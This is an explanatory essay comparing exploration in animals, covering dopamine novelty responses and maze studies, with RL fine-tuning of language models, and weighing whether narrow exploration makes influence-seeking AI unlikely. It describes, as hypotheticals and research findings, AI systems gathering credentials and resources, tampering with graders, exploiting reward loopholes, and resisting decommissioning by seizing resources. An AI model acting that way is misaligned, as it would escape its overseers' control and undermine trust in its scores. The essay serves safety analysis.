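# Exploration in animals and in the reinforcement learning of language models, and what it means for influence-seeking AI

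## The argument from limited exploration

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. The term refers both to the way animals and people come to repeat what has been rewarded and to a family of algorithms that train machines on the same principle. In both cases, the learner has to find out how good its options are, usually by exploring, which means trying some of them without knowing how they will turn out. Animals seem to come equipped for exploration, since the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, respond to unfamiliar things as well as to rewarding ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now go through reinforcement learning too, but they mostly try things they were already inclined to do. Some people infer from this difference that training is unlikely to teach language models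 to seek money, access and control. The inference matters because many of the more serious worries about AI concern systems that do seek those things.

### Policy, reward and rollout

Someone who moves to a new city tries restaurants for a few weeks and finds a favourite. Each evening after that, she can go back to it (exploitation) or try somewhere else (exploration). She may miss a better restaurant nearby if she always goes back, but she will eat a lot of mediocre dinners if she never does. Morishita and Suzuki (2026) use this "restaurant problem" to introduce the trade-off in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, and add that no single solution works in every environment.

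The standard terms fit her case. Her *policy* gives the probability that she chooses each restaurant on a given kind of evening. The *reward* is the score she would give the meal. A *rollout* is one complete attempt that ends in a score, here one evening out. Learning means changing the policy in response to rewards, so that she goes more often to places that served her well. In many accounts, the size of the change depends on the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward she got and the reward she expected, so a superb dinner at a place she already thought superb changes her policy very little.

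*Exploration* is trying actions whose value is not yet known, which means giving up some immediate reward, though the amount varies. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (2026) points out that reading restaurant reviews before ordering is a form of exploration that gives up almost nothing. A diner who tries an unknown restaurant gives up a dinner she could have counted on. In *random* exploration, she sometimes picks at random a restaurant other than her favourite. In *directed* exploration, she picks a restaurant because she knows little about it, so she needs some record of what she has tried. Morishita and Suzuki report evidence that people do both, and that the two depend on different parts of the prefrontal cortex.

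She can also explore within a single evening, by asking the waiter what is good. The counterpart in AI is *in-episode exploration*, in which an agent investigates its surroundings during a task, for instance by opening files to see what they contain. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied this by having fully trained models play a game of combining elements to make new ones. In-episode exploration is easy to confuse with exploration by the training algorithm, which draws varied rollouts and learns from their scores. A model may investigate a great deal within each attempt even when all its attempts are much alike.

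### How a language model gets its policy

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. In *pretraining*, the network reads an enormous body of mostly human writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. The resulting *pretrained model* already has a policy in the sense above, since it gives a probability to every possible continuation of any text. *RL fine-tuning* starts from this model. The model receives a task and writes several complete attempts. Each attempt gets a score from human preferences, a learned grader, or an automatic check, such as a test of whether the answer to a sum is right. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the better attempts more probable. Researchers call this *on-policy sampling* because the attempts come from the current model. *Echo Chamber*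 (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes RL fine-tuning as a crucial step in training models for advanced mathematics and coding.

In the restaurant analogy, the model is like a newcomer who has read every review of the city's restaurants before her first night out. She starts with strong and often excellent inclinations about where to eat, then refines them as she tries restaurants herself.

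Pretraining rewards the network only for matching the next piece of text, whatever that text might lead to. A LessWrong essay, *power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026), calls a model trained this way "consequence-blind", because nothing in pretraining favours gathering computing power in order to predict better later. RL fine-tuning rewards consequences, since the score depends on how the whole attempt turned out. Worries about influence-seeking are therefore mostly about RL fine-tuning.

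### Influence-seeking

*Influence-seeking* means acquiring resources, access or control that would help with many different goals. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the concern in *What failure looks like* (2019), with cases that range from subtle to overt. In one, an AI system makes reasonable-looking policy recommendations so that more people will come to it for advice, which looks from outside like good service. In another, an automated law-enforcement system behaves badly, and when people notice and try to decommission it, it begins seizing resources and defending itself.

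Influence here includes money, computing power and login credentials as well as sway over people. The argument concerns *broad* influence-seeking, which carries over from task to task. An example is an agent that collects the credentials of every server within reach because some of them will probably be useful. An agent that logs in to a server only to get a file its task requires is seeking influence narrowly. The LessWrong essay suggests that an early form of power-seeking may look like this narrow kind.

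Seeking influence also differs from seeking reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score on the current episode, and treats influence-seekers as a separate type that is harder to notice. A reward-seeker might tamper with the grader and stop there, whereas an influence-seeker wants a good score mainly because it leads to something else, such as wider deployment.

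### The argument in five steps

1. Animals and people learn that money, status and control pay off partly because they try many things.
2. RL fine-tuning strengthens only behaviour that the model samples, meaning behaviour that turns up in its rollouts.
3. The model samples near the pretrained model: its rollouts are mostly things that the pretrained model had a fair chance of writing.
4. Broad influence-seeking is rare among those things.
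5. So RL fine-tuning is less likely to discover broad influence-seeking than a learner that explored as widely as animals do.

The conclusion is only that narrow exploration makes a model less likely to become influence-seeking, not that it makes this impossible. Steps 2 to 4 would by themselves suggest that training seldom leads a model to discover influence-seeking. Step 1, about animals and people, is meant to explain why humans discover it so often even though they also learn from reward.

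Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, draws a similar contrast. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people in pretraining, whereas humans built language, science and industry through reinforcement learning and planning. This doesn't reassure him, because he thinks imitation will never carry a model far past what humans already know. He therefore expects developers to keep working until they have systems that search for whatever achieves a goal, and he expects such systems to be ruthless by default.

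### Where each premise could fail

Any one of the four premises could be false with the other three true.

People might learn the value of money and status by watching others rather than by trying things themselves. Morishita and Suzuki give the example of Adélie penguins, which wait at the water's edge for one bird to go in and follow if no predator appears. People similarly learn about options they have never tried. A child can learn what money is for from parents and stories, long before earning any. A taste for status might also be largely inborn. If social learning and inborn tastes account for most human ambition, wide exploration is not its main source, and the lack of such exploration in language models would not be much of a safeguard. Byrnes takes the opposite view in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, arguing that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour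 of brains.

The premise that training strengthens only what the model samples could be false, because all of a network's behaviour depends on the same parameters. An update that makes one behaviour more probable will also change the probability of others, including some that appeared in no rollout.

Sampling could also drift, because on-policy sampling draws from the current model, which may be very different from the pretrained one after thousands of small adjustments. Christiano's essay describes the process as a search that gradually modifies successful policies. He finds this somewhat reassuring because a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help its score. But he also thinks that later, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal would.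 A behaviour that sampling could not reach at the start could then develop gradually. Developers could also add exploration deliberately, for example with a *novelty bonus*, an extra value for unfamiliar options that shrinks as they become familiar.

Human writing is full of people who pursue wealth and office, and a model trained to continue that writing can play such a person. The LessWrong essay grants that, although pretraining gives a model no incentive of its own to gain power, the model may still seek power while simulating someone who does. How often a pretrained model seeks influence will depend on its tasks. It has little opportunity to do so when asked to prove theorems, but a lot when it runs a business with a bank account.

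Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on how rare the behaviour is. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Many texts are still so improbable that a training run with a finite number of rollouts will in practice never contain them. The paper studies correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields, but the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand rollouts give a chance of about 0.1 per cent, and ten million make at least one appearance almost certain. One appearance may change the model little, particularly if other attempts in the same batch score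 just as well.

### Three questions inside "discover"

The word "discover" in the conclusion covers at least three different questions, and different kinds of evidence answer them.

*Does the model sample the strategy during training?* Limited exploration bears most directly on this question, which is about how often the strategy appears in rollouts. In principle, researchers can answer it by reading the rollouts. In practice, this is hard because the advice-giving system in Christiano's first case would produce a transcript full of sensible advice.

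*Does reward strengthen it?* If an agent gathers credentials that it never uses, and its attempts score no better as a result, training will not systematically make credential-gathering more common. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), proposes thinking of reward as something that builds up particular computations inside the model. His example is a robot rewarded for picking up trash, where the reward reinforces the computations that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. On this view, reward strengthens influence-seeking if the computations behind it helped to earn the score. Christiano expects that they would in sufficiently capable systems, because doing well in training is itself a good way to gain influence. Experiments have examined a related behaviour, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a route that the designers did not intend.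 *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with built-in loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. The models sampled an unintended strategy, and reward strengthened it. But exploiting a loophole in one game is much narrower than gathering resources for use anywhere.

A model might acquire the strategy without ever having sampled it in training, through *generalization*. Suppose the diner learns that befriending the waiter gets her a better table. On her first trip abroad she befriends the hotel clerk, though nobody has ever rewarded her for that. For language models, the worry is that many harmless, task-specific lessons add up to a general habit of acquiring useful things. Counting influence-seeking rollouts in training would not detect this in advance, because there might be none, so researchers would have to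 observe the trained model in new situations. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, assumes a similar effect: when training in one environment makes a model reason more often about how the grader will score it, the model also does so somewhat more often in other environments. The author expects this spillover to be larger the more similar the environments are.

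## How dopamine responds to novelty

The response of dopamine neurons to unfamiliar sights and sounds provides some of the support for the argument's first premise, about how widely animals and people explore. An influential theory treats that response as a small extra reward for exploring, but the evidence for the theory is mixed. Gershman (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, calls the research on responses to novelty "rather puzzling and contradictory".

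### The reward prediction error

The theory starts from a formula for the reward prediction error, usually written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived. *V(s)* is the value of the animal's previous situation, meaning its estimate of all the reward to come from there, and *V(s′)* is the value of its current situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. After each step, the animal updates *V(s)* by adding a fraction of δ to it, and this fraction is called the learning rate. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) gives a simple example with no later rewards. Someone who expects £10 and gets £16 has a prediction error of £6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 she will expect £13 next time.

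The term for future value allows a cue that predicts reward to make δ positive before the reward arrives. Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. At first the tone means nothing to the monkey, so δ is 0 at the tone and 1 at the juice. After training, the tone has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict when the tone will come, so δ is 1 at the tone. At the juice, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is −1.

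In 1997, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported this pattern in dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaque monkeys. According to Diederen and Fletcher, the neurons fired in response to unexpected juice but not to expected juice. When a picture reliably came before the juice, they fired in response to the picture instead, and their firing fell below its usual rate if the expected juice did not come. Drug studies suggest that the signal affects learning in people. Volunteers who took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, showed larger prediction-error signals and won more money in a learning task than volunteers who took a dopamine blocker.

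### What the formula leaves out

Suppose a cat hears a sound it has never heard before. No reward comes with it, so *r* is 0. The cat has learned nothing about what follows the sound, so both values are also 0, which makes δ 0. If dopamine neurons signalled only δ, they would not react to the sound.

Dopamine neurons respond to novel stimuli. *Dopamine* (Kakade and Dayan, 2002) tries to explain these responses, including a recording in which new sounds made a cat's dopamine neurons fire in a burst and then drop below their normal rate. Such responses shrink as the stimulus becomes familiar, though they can last for many trials if the stimulus is very conspicuous.

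The standard theory can explain part of the puzzle. In an experiment that Kakade and Dayan discuss, a monkey sat in front of two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. Dopamine neurons fired briefly even when the door of the empty box opened, and then their firing dipped. Kakade and Dayan propose that for a fraction of a second the monkey could not tell which door was opening. If the food is worth 2 and both doors are equally likely to open, the ambiguous moment is worth 1, so δ is +1 when a door opens and −1 when the monkey sees that it belongs to the empty box. A new sound could have the same effect in a laboratory where juice often follows a sound. But dopamine neurons also respond to new stimuli that do not predict reward, and Kakade and Dayan conclude that explaining the response to novelty requires extending the theory.

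It is also unclear whether the neurons respond to novelty or to surprise. A strange sound that breaks a silence, for example, is both new and unexpected. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes the two by what a brain must do to detect them. Detecting novelty requires checking whether anything in memory matches the stimulus, while detecting surprise requires comparing what happened with what was expected. A slot machine can therefore keep surprising a player for years after it has stopped being new to her.

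The reward prediction error is a kind of surprise about reward, while a novelty bonus is supposed to depend on familiarity. Barto and colleagues argue that researchers often use "surprise" and "novelty" interchangeably and so fail to ask whether a given response depends on a prediction or on a search of memory. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* (Koster, Seow and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that partly separates the two. Sixty people saw photographs of vehicles that told them whether to press a key when a circle appeared. Half the photographs were new and half were familiar, so the arrival of a new one wasn't surprising. People still responded slightly faster after new photographs, averaging 575 milliseconds compared with 589 after familiar ones, even though they got no feedback on their answers. The study didn't measure dopamine, so it can't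 establish what the neurons respond to.

### Two kinds of bonus

Kakade and Dayan propose that dopamine neurons carry information about bonuses as well as reward. A bonus here is a fictitious quantity that the learner adds to its calculations so that it will explore. They distinguish two kinds of bonus.

A *novelty bonus* enters the formula in the same place as reward:

δ = r + n + γV(s′) − V(s)

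Here *n* is the bonus, which shrinks with familiarity. Since the learner treats *n* like any other reward, situations that lead to new things also gain value, and an animal can plan a route to a place it hasn't visited. This is useful in moderation, but if *n* shrinks too slowly, the animal will keep passing up food to visit places that offer only novelty.

A *shaping bonus*, an idea from the computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell, avoids this problem. Each situation has a *potential*, φ, which is high if the situation is new. The prediction error then includes only the change in potential. Without discounting, the formula is:

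δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

If a new room has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, the animal gains 1 when it enters the room and loses 1 when it leaves. The bonuses cancel over the trip, so they cannot change which course of action is best in the long run. They can still change what the animal tries first, because the gain comes before the loss. Kakade and Dayan note that a fixed shaping bonus amounts to starting with optimistic estimates, which experience then corrects. They add that the bonuses may change which course of action is best if the potential shrinks as things become familiar, which one would expect of a response to novelty.

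The two kinds of bonus differ in when the dip in firing should appear. With a shaping bonus, a dip should follow the burst from the first trial, whereas with a novelty bonus, a dip can appear only after a few trials of learning, and only if the bonus lasts long enough for the animal to begin predicting it. The cat's neurons did show a dip, but it's unclear from the recording how the dip developed over the early trials, so we can't use it to distinguish between the two. Machine learning researchers also use a third kind of bonus, which grows with the time since the learner last visited a situation. Kakade and Dayan found no sign of it in the dopamine data, though they point out that the tasks gave the monkeys little reason to keep exploring.

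### How a bonus changes choices

The diner from the restaurant problem can show what a bonus does. Her favourite restaurant is worth 0.5 to her. She thinks a new one is worth 0.3, and for now suppose she is right. If she always picks the option with the higher estimate, she will never visit the new restaurant. Now suppose that when she considers her *n*th visit to the new restaurant, she adds a bonus of 0.4/√*n* to its estimate.

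| Visit to the new restaurant | Bonus | Estimate plus bonus | Value of the favourite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | New |
| 2nd | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.50 | New |
| 3rd | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.50 | New |
| 4th | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 5th | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Favourite |

She goes three times, is indifferent about a fourth visit, and then stops going. If she makes the fourth visit, she has lost 0.2 on each of four evenings through curiosity, or 0.8 in total.

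The bonus helps when her estimate is too low. Suppose the new restaurant is really worth 0.8. She would never learn this without the bonus, because she would never go. If the bonus leads her to try it, her first dinner gives a prediction error of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and at a learning rate of 0.5 her estimate rises to 0.55. That is already higher than her estimate for her favourite, so she no longer needs a bonus to go back.

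However, a bonus of this size widens a learner's choices only to options that the learner has noticed and already rates not too far below the best. If she had thought a restaurant was worth only 0.05, the bonus would have raised it to 0.45 and she would still have skipped it. The bonus also does nothing for a restaurant she has never heard of.

Optimistic starting estimates can produce nearly the same behaviour without counting visits. If she initially values the new restaurant at 0.7, her learning rate is 0.2, and the dinners are really worth 0.3, her estimate falls to 0.62, 0.56, 0.505 and then 0.46. She again stops after four visits, but this time because each dinner was disappointing and produced a negative prediction error.

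### Do people pay for novelty?

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) tested for this kind of optimism. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner and made 300 choices, each among four landscape photographs. Every photograph had its own fixed chance of paying £1, about one in three on average, and people could learn that chance only by choosing the photograph. The experimenters occasionally replaced one photograph with another.

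Before the game, the experimenters had shown participants half of the photographs several times, without payoffs. When one of these familiar pictures entered the game, participants knew no more about its chance of paying than they did about a new picture's. Both groups of pictures also had the same distribution of payoffs. A preference for the new ones would therefore be a preference for novelty itself, since neither greater uncertainty nor better odds could justify it.

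The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's choices to estimate the initial value that person gave to new and familiar pictures. On average, new pictures started at £0.41 and familiar ones at £0.37, a bonus of about 4 pence for novelty. Individuals varied widely, from an apparent penalty of 17 per cent to a bonus of 53 per cent. The effect and the sample are both small, but the effect is in the direction the bonus theory predicts. The result also suggests that people use novelty as a stand-in for uncertainty, which is usually reasonable outside the laboratory but lets a manufacturer attract buyers by putting an old product in a new package.

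Wittmann and colleagues used the scans to look for the bonus in the *striatum*, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. For every trial, they calculated an ordinary prediction error and the extra error that the novelty bonus would cause. Activity in the lower part of the striatum, the *ventral striatum*, tracked both. People whose choices showed a larger bonus also had a stronger novelty signal there.

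None of this shows that dopamine made anyone explore. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, and activity in the striatum need not reflect dopamine. Even if it did, as Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge, another region could have driven the choices while the striatum merely reflected them. A stronger test is to change dopamine levels and measure the effect on behaviour. Koster and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys given a drug that blocks the reabsorption of dopamine became more likely to choose new options over familiar ones. This is evidence that dopamine can increase novelty seeking, but the drug raises dopamine in general, so the experiment doesn't show that the brief burst after a new stimulus leads an animal to explore.

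The same initial signal may also lead to opposite behaviour. Gruber and Ranganath (2019), in *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, suggest that an unexpected event first triggers an assessment of whether it is a threat. Someone who hears a bang in an unfamiliar neighbourhood may go to look if she thinks it was a popping cork, but will hurry away if she thinks it was a gunshot. On their account, dopamine promotes exploration only after the assessment favours curiosity.

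### Different signals in different places

Dopamine neurons do not all send the same signal, which complicates the bonus theory. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, gave monkeys liquid rewards and unpleasant puffs of air to the face. Only some of the dopamine neurons behaved as a signal of value should, responding when the monkeys could expect a reward and falling silent when they could expect a puff. A later review, *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010), describes dopamine responses to aversive and alerting events as well as to rewarding ones.

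The difference matters for how dopamine responds to novelty. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) recorded from the dopamine fibres that run into the striatum of mice, using a protein that glows when the fibres are active. They compared the ventral striatum with the *tail* of the striatum, at the back. The mice smelled new odours, some followed by a drop of water and others by nothing.

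In the tail of the striatum, dopamine fibres responded strongly to a new odour in 12 mice, and the response was clearly smaller after five presentations. In the ventral striatum, the researchers found no response to new odours in 13 mice, even on the first presentation. The fibres there responded to water from the start, and over about two weeks of training they began responding to the odour that predicted it. This is what the original formula predicts for a learner that begins with no expectations and no bonus.

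New odours also produced no response in the ventral striatum of a group of mice that, perhaps unlike the earlier mice, had reason to associate them with something good. The researchers had trained this group with new odours every day for a week, and some of those odours brought water. In the tail of the striatum, 91 per cent of presentations produced a response.

The signal in the tail probably does not represent optimism about reward. The fibres there also responded to a quiet tone and to a puff of air. When a new odour predicted a puff, the response to the odour faded much less than when it predicted nothing. Menegas and colleagues conclude that the tail signals how noteworthy a stimulus is, whether good or bad, and that researchers should model novelty responses separately from reward prediction error. If they are right, the novelty response might still make a mouse pay attention, but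 it would not make a new option seem valuable the way the diner's bonus does.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wittmann and colleagues, who found signs of a novelty bonus in the ventral striatum, where the mice showed none. Besides the difference in species, the people had to choose among pictures, whereas the mice received odours whatever they did. Blood oxygen, measured in the people, is also a much less direct measure of dopamine than the light from dopamine fibres recorded in the mice. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but the two studies cannot show which. The mouse experiment provides better evidence about dopamine itself but little about choice.

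### Novelty as a measure of uncertainty

*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) gives the novelty response a more precise role, based on how uncertainty shrinks with experience. If an option's payoffs typically vary by an amount *S*, the uncertainty about its average payoff after *n* tries is roughly *S*/√*n*. A learner that adds a bonus proportional to this uncertainty explores options it knows little about and gradually stops as it learns. The diner's bonus of 0.4/√*n* has this form, with *S* equal to 0.4.

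The model explains how a brain could calculate such a bonus. Two pathways run through the striatum. One strengthens mainly when outcomes are better than expected, the other mainly when they are worse. The difference between them reflects an option's average payoff, *Q*, and their sum reflects how much the payoffs vary, *S*. Dopamine boosts the first pathway and damps the second, and the arithmetic works out so that the option's total appeal, leaving aside random noise, is:

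appeal = Q + λDS

Here *D* is the amount of dopamine and λ is the strength of its effect. If *D* is proportional to 1/√*n*, the second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In the model, *D* can also vary at random, and it varies more for newer options. This adds random exploration to the directed exploration produced by the bonus.

Wang and colleagues checked the assumption about *D* against recordings of 58 dopamine neurons from an earlier experiment, in which monkeys saw new pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The neurons' firing between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared did not depend on the probability of juice, but it fell as the monkey saw the picture more often. Their firing between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds came to depend on the probability of juice.

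The early response faded with repetition, but faster than an efficient explorer's should. A power of *n* with an exponent of −0.791 fit it best, whereas the ideal formula, the inverse square root, has an exponent of −0.5. With the fitted exponent, the diner would visit the new restaurant twice instead of three or four times. The response also levelled off above zero, which in the model creates a lasting preference for options with variable payoffs, even when there is nothing left to learn about them.

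Wang and colleagues also applied the model to behaviour, using people's choices between two gambles in an earlier experiment. The version with both directed and random exploration fitted best. That experiment measured choices but not dopamine, so the result supports the exploration strategy more than the claim about how the brain carries it out. The monkeys in the main analysis made no choices; they watched pictures and sometimes received juice.

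The monkey recordings also call for caution because they do not separate novelty from uncertainty. The monkeys learned something about a picture's payoff each time they saw it, so both fell together. Wittmann and colleagues did separate the two in people, and found that they preferred new pictures even though these were no more uncertain than familiar ones. The neurons' location is another reason for caution, because Wang and colleagues think the neurons they recorded probably sent fibres to the ventral striatum, where the mouse study found no novelty response.

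### Wanting to know in advance

Dopamine neurons also respond to information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, found that macaque monkeys offered water rewards of varying size wanted to know the size in advance. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes the design of this line of experiments. After choosing one target, a monkey always saw a cue that revealed whether the reward would be large or small. A second target led to such a cue only half the time, and a third never did. Monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second and the second to the third, although knowing earlier didn't change how much water they got.

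According to the review *To know or not to know?*, midbrain dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of this information. Gruber and Ranganath report that monkeys and people will give up part of a reward to get the information. The formula can account for this by counting information as part of *r*, so that an animal can have an "information prediction error" when it learns more or less than it expected.

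Alternatively, the monkeys may have enjoyed looking forward to a large drink. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a proposal by Iigaya and colleagues that good news makes the wait more pleasant, by an amount that depends on how surprising the news is. This would also produce signals that look like information prediction errors, even if information had no value in itself. The paper's scalp recordings from people fit either explanation. A brain-imaging study, *The value of what's to come*, found that activity in the human midbrain matched a model based on the pleasure of anticipation.

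Whichever account is right, the cues in the monkey experiments were familiar, so a novelty bonus cannot explain the monkeys' preference for them. The preference is more like wanting to open an envelope early. The monkeys never had to do anything new to satisfy it, and what they learned didn't help them get more water.

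## How widely animals explore, and what they find

The argument's first premise is that animals and people learn that money, status and control are rewarding partly because they try many things. There is good evidence that animals explore widely, at least when it comes to places and objects, but much weaker evidence that exploring teaches them to value influence.

### A night in the labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) left laboratory mice undisturbed for a night with access to a maze of dark tunnels. The tunnels forked at six successive levels and led to 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. For ten thirsty mice, this port was the only source of water, and it released a drop when poked, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice had food and water in their home cage and got nothing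 from the port. All the mice could move freely between cage and maze.

One of the mice with water at home barely entered the maze, and the researchers excluded it. The other nine spent 44 per cent of the seven-hour night there, compared with 47 per cent for the thirsty mice. Rosenberg and colleagues classify 95 per cent of the nine mice's time in the maze as exploration. This figure is generous because they count everything except walking straight to the exit, including stops to groom or nap. Still, these mice kept exploring all night in a maze that had no food or water for them. The thirsty mice also kept exploring long after they knew where the water was. After a drink, they wandered off into the maze about 90 per cent of the time.

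All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance takes six correct decisions, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would get all six right about once in 729 tries. After about ten drinks, the mice could find their way efficiently, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips followed the shortest route. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears. Mice need about 10,000 trials to reach their best performance, and they never get very good.

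Exploration probably explains part of the difference. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used computational models of mice in a similar labyrinth. Their results suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the animal is building a picture of its surroundings. Mutant mice that lacked two brain regions usually associated with such learning could still learn the maze, but they took longer, mainly because they explored inefficiently.

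Other studies link early exploration to later success. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to master a maze, and those that explored more at the start took fewer days. In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), children found a goal in a virtual maze more easily if they had explored more beforehand without prompting. Both findings are correlations, and quick learners may simply be more curious. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) provides causal evidence, but from artificial agents. Changing how much an agent explored changed the structure of the map it learned. The paths of Rosenberg's mice showed a similar association, though nobody had varied how much the mice explored.

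### Many places, few methods

The labyrinth mice searched well using a small set of habits. One typical mouse made 76 visits to dead ends, counting repeats, to see half of them. An animal with a perfect memory and a full map would need 32 visits, and one that turned at random would need about 140. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over random turning to a few tendencies, such as continuing forward at a junction and alternating left and right turns. A simulated mouse with only these tendencies was 87 per cent as efficient as a real one.

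The tendencies were nearly identical in all 19 mice, whether or not they got water from the port. Rosenberg and colleagues think they may be inherited, because tunnels are part of a mouse's natural environment. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* suggests that preferences for certain escape routes may be inherited too. Mice in that study learned the layout of an arena by exploring it, but they already tended to favour short, direct routes to shelter and did not have to learn each route's value by trying it under threat.

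This matters for the premise because seeking status or control is a behaviour, and a mouse can visit every tunnel in a maze without trying any behaviour except walking and turning. Its inherited habits also make it more like a pretrained language model than the argument implies, because both start learning from reward with strong inclinations from an earlier process.

Monkeys provide better evidence that animals explore what they can *do*. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys repeatedly took apart a mechanical puzzle of pins, hooks and hasps, and got better at it, without being given food for it. Harlow attributed this to a drive to manipulate things. A monkey that opens a latch is controlling a small part of its surroundings, so this behavior is closer to influence-seeking than anything the mice did. But the open latch gave the monkeys nothing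 they could use for another purpose, so they may have enjoyed the manipulation without learning that control is useful.

### Artificial agents in the same tests

In *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023) tested whether a machine rewarded for novelty would explore as well as animals do. They used Plan2Explore, an artificial agent that learns to predict its surroundings and gets a bonus for going where its predictions are uncertain. They put it in virtual versions of the labyrinth and of a test with an unfamiliar object. It behaved like animals in some respects, but was "dramatically less efficient than mice" at exploring the labyrinth.

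A curiosity bonus is therefore not enough to make an agent explore efficiently. However, evolution has probably given mice good innate habits for searching tunnels, while Plan2Explore had to learn how to search. The comparison partly reflects this difference, so it doesn't show that artificial curiosity is weaker than a mouse's.

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) compared how mice and an artificial agent called Dreamer respond to an unfamiliar object. Some mice entered a box that already held a small rubber ball, while for others the ball was added after ten minutes. The mice were quicker to interact with the ball when it was added later. Dreamer was slower in that case, as though time in the empty box had made it less responsive to change. Changing how Dreamer reused its past experience in training removed the delay.

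Some artificial agents explore well without any such help. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained simple agents to forage and survive in arenas that varied from one attempt to the next. The agents learned to explore in a structured way and to remember patches of food, much as foraging insects and rodents do. How well an agent explores therefore depends a great deal on what its training environment requires.

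People don't always explore more than mice, either. In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play a video-game version of Rosenberg's labyrinth in which they could see only a short distance ahead. In an hour, the people collected about 16 rewards on average, compared with about 19 for the mice. But the mice kept exploring once they knew the route, while the people stopped.

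This is some evidence against a simple version of the first premise, on which the species that explores most should be the most ambitious. But the comparison has a weakness: the people were paid for each reward and had an hour to collect them, so they had good reason to stick to the route. They might well explore more in a place where they lived.

### Animals avoid the new as well

A mouse that approaches something unfamiliar may find food or a predator. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, placed an unfamiliar object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. At first, every mouse approached cautiously, with its nose forward and its tail behind it, a posture that made retreat easy. Some mice later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, but others never did.

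In a further test, nine mice met a familiar object where they did not expect it. They too were cautious at first but soon relaxed, and they spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. Unfamiliarity itself, not just a lack of interest, seems to have discouraged the second group.

Dopamine contributes to this caution. Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, where new odours had produced a strong response in earlier mouse experiments. The treated mice spent more time near the new object than untreated mice did. So the dopamine response to novelty restrains exploration, at least in this part of the brain. Akiti and colleagues propose that the response represents an initial estimate of threat, which experience can then correct. This estimate works like the shaping bonus described earlier, except that it makes the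 new object seem worse than neutral.

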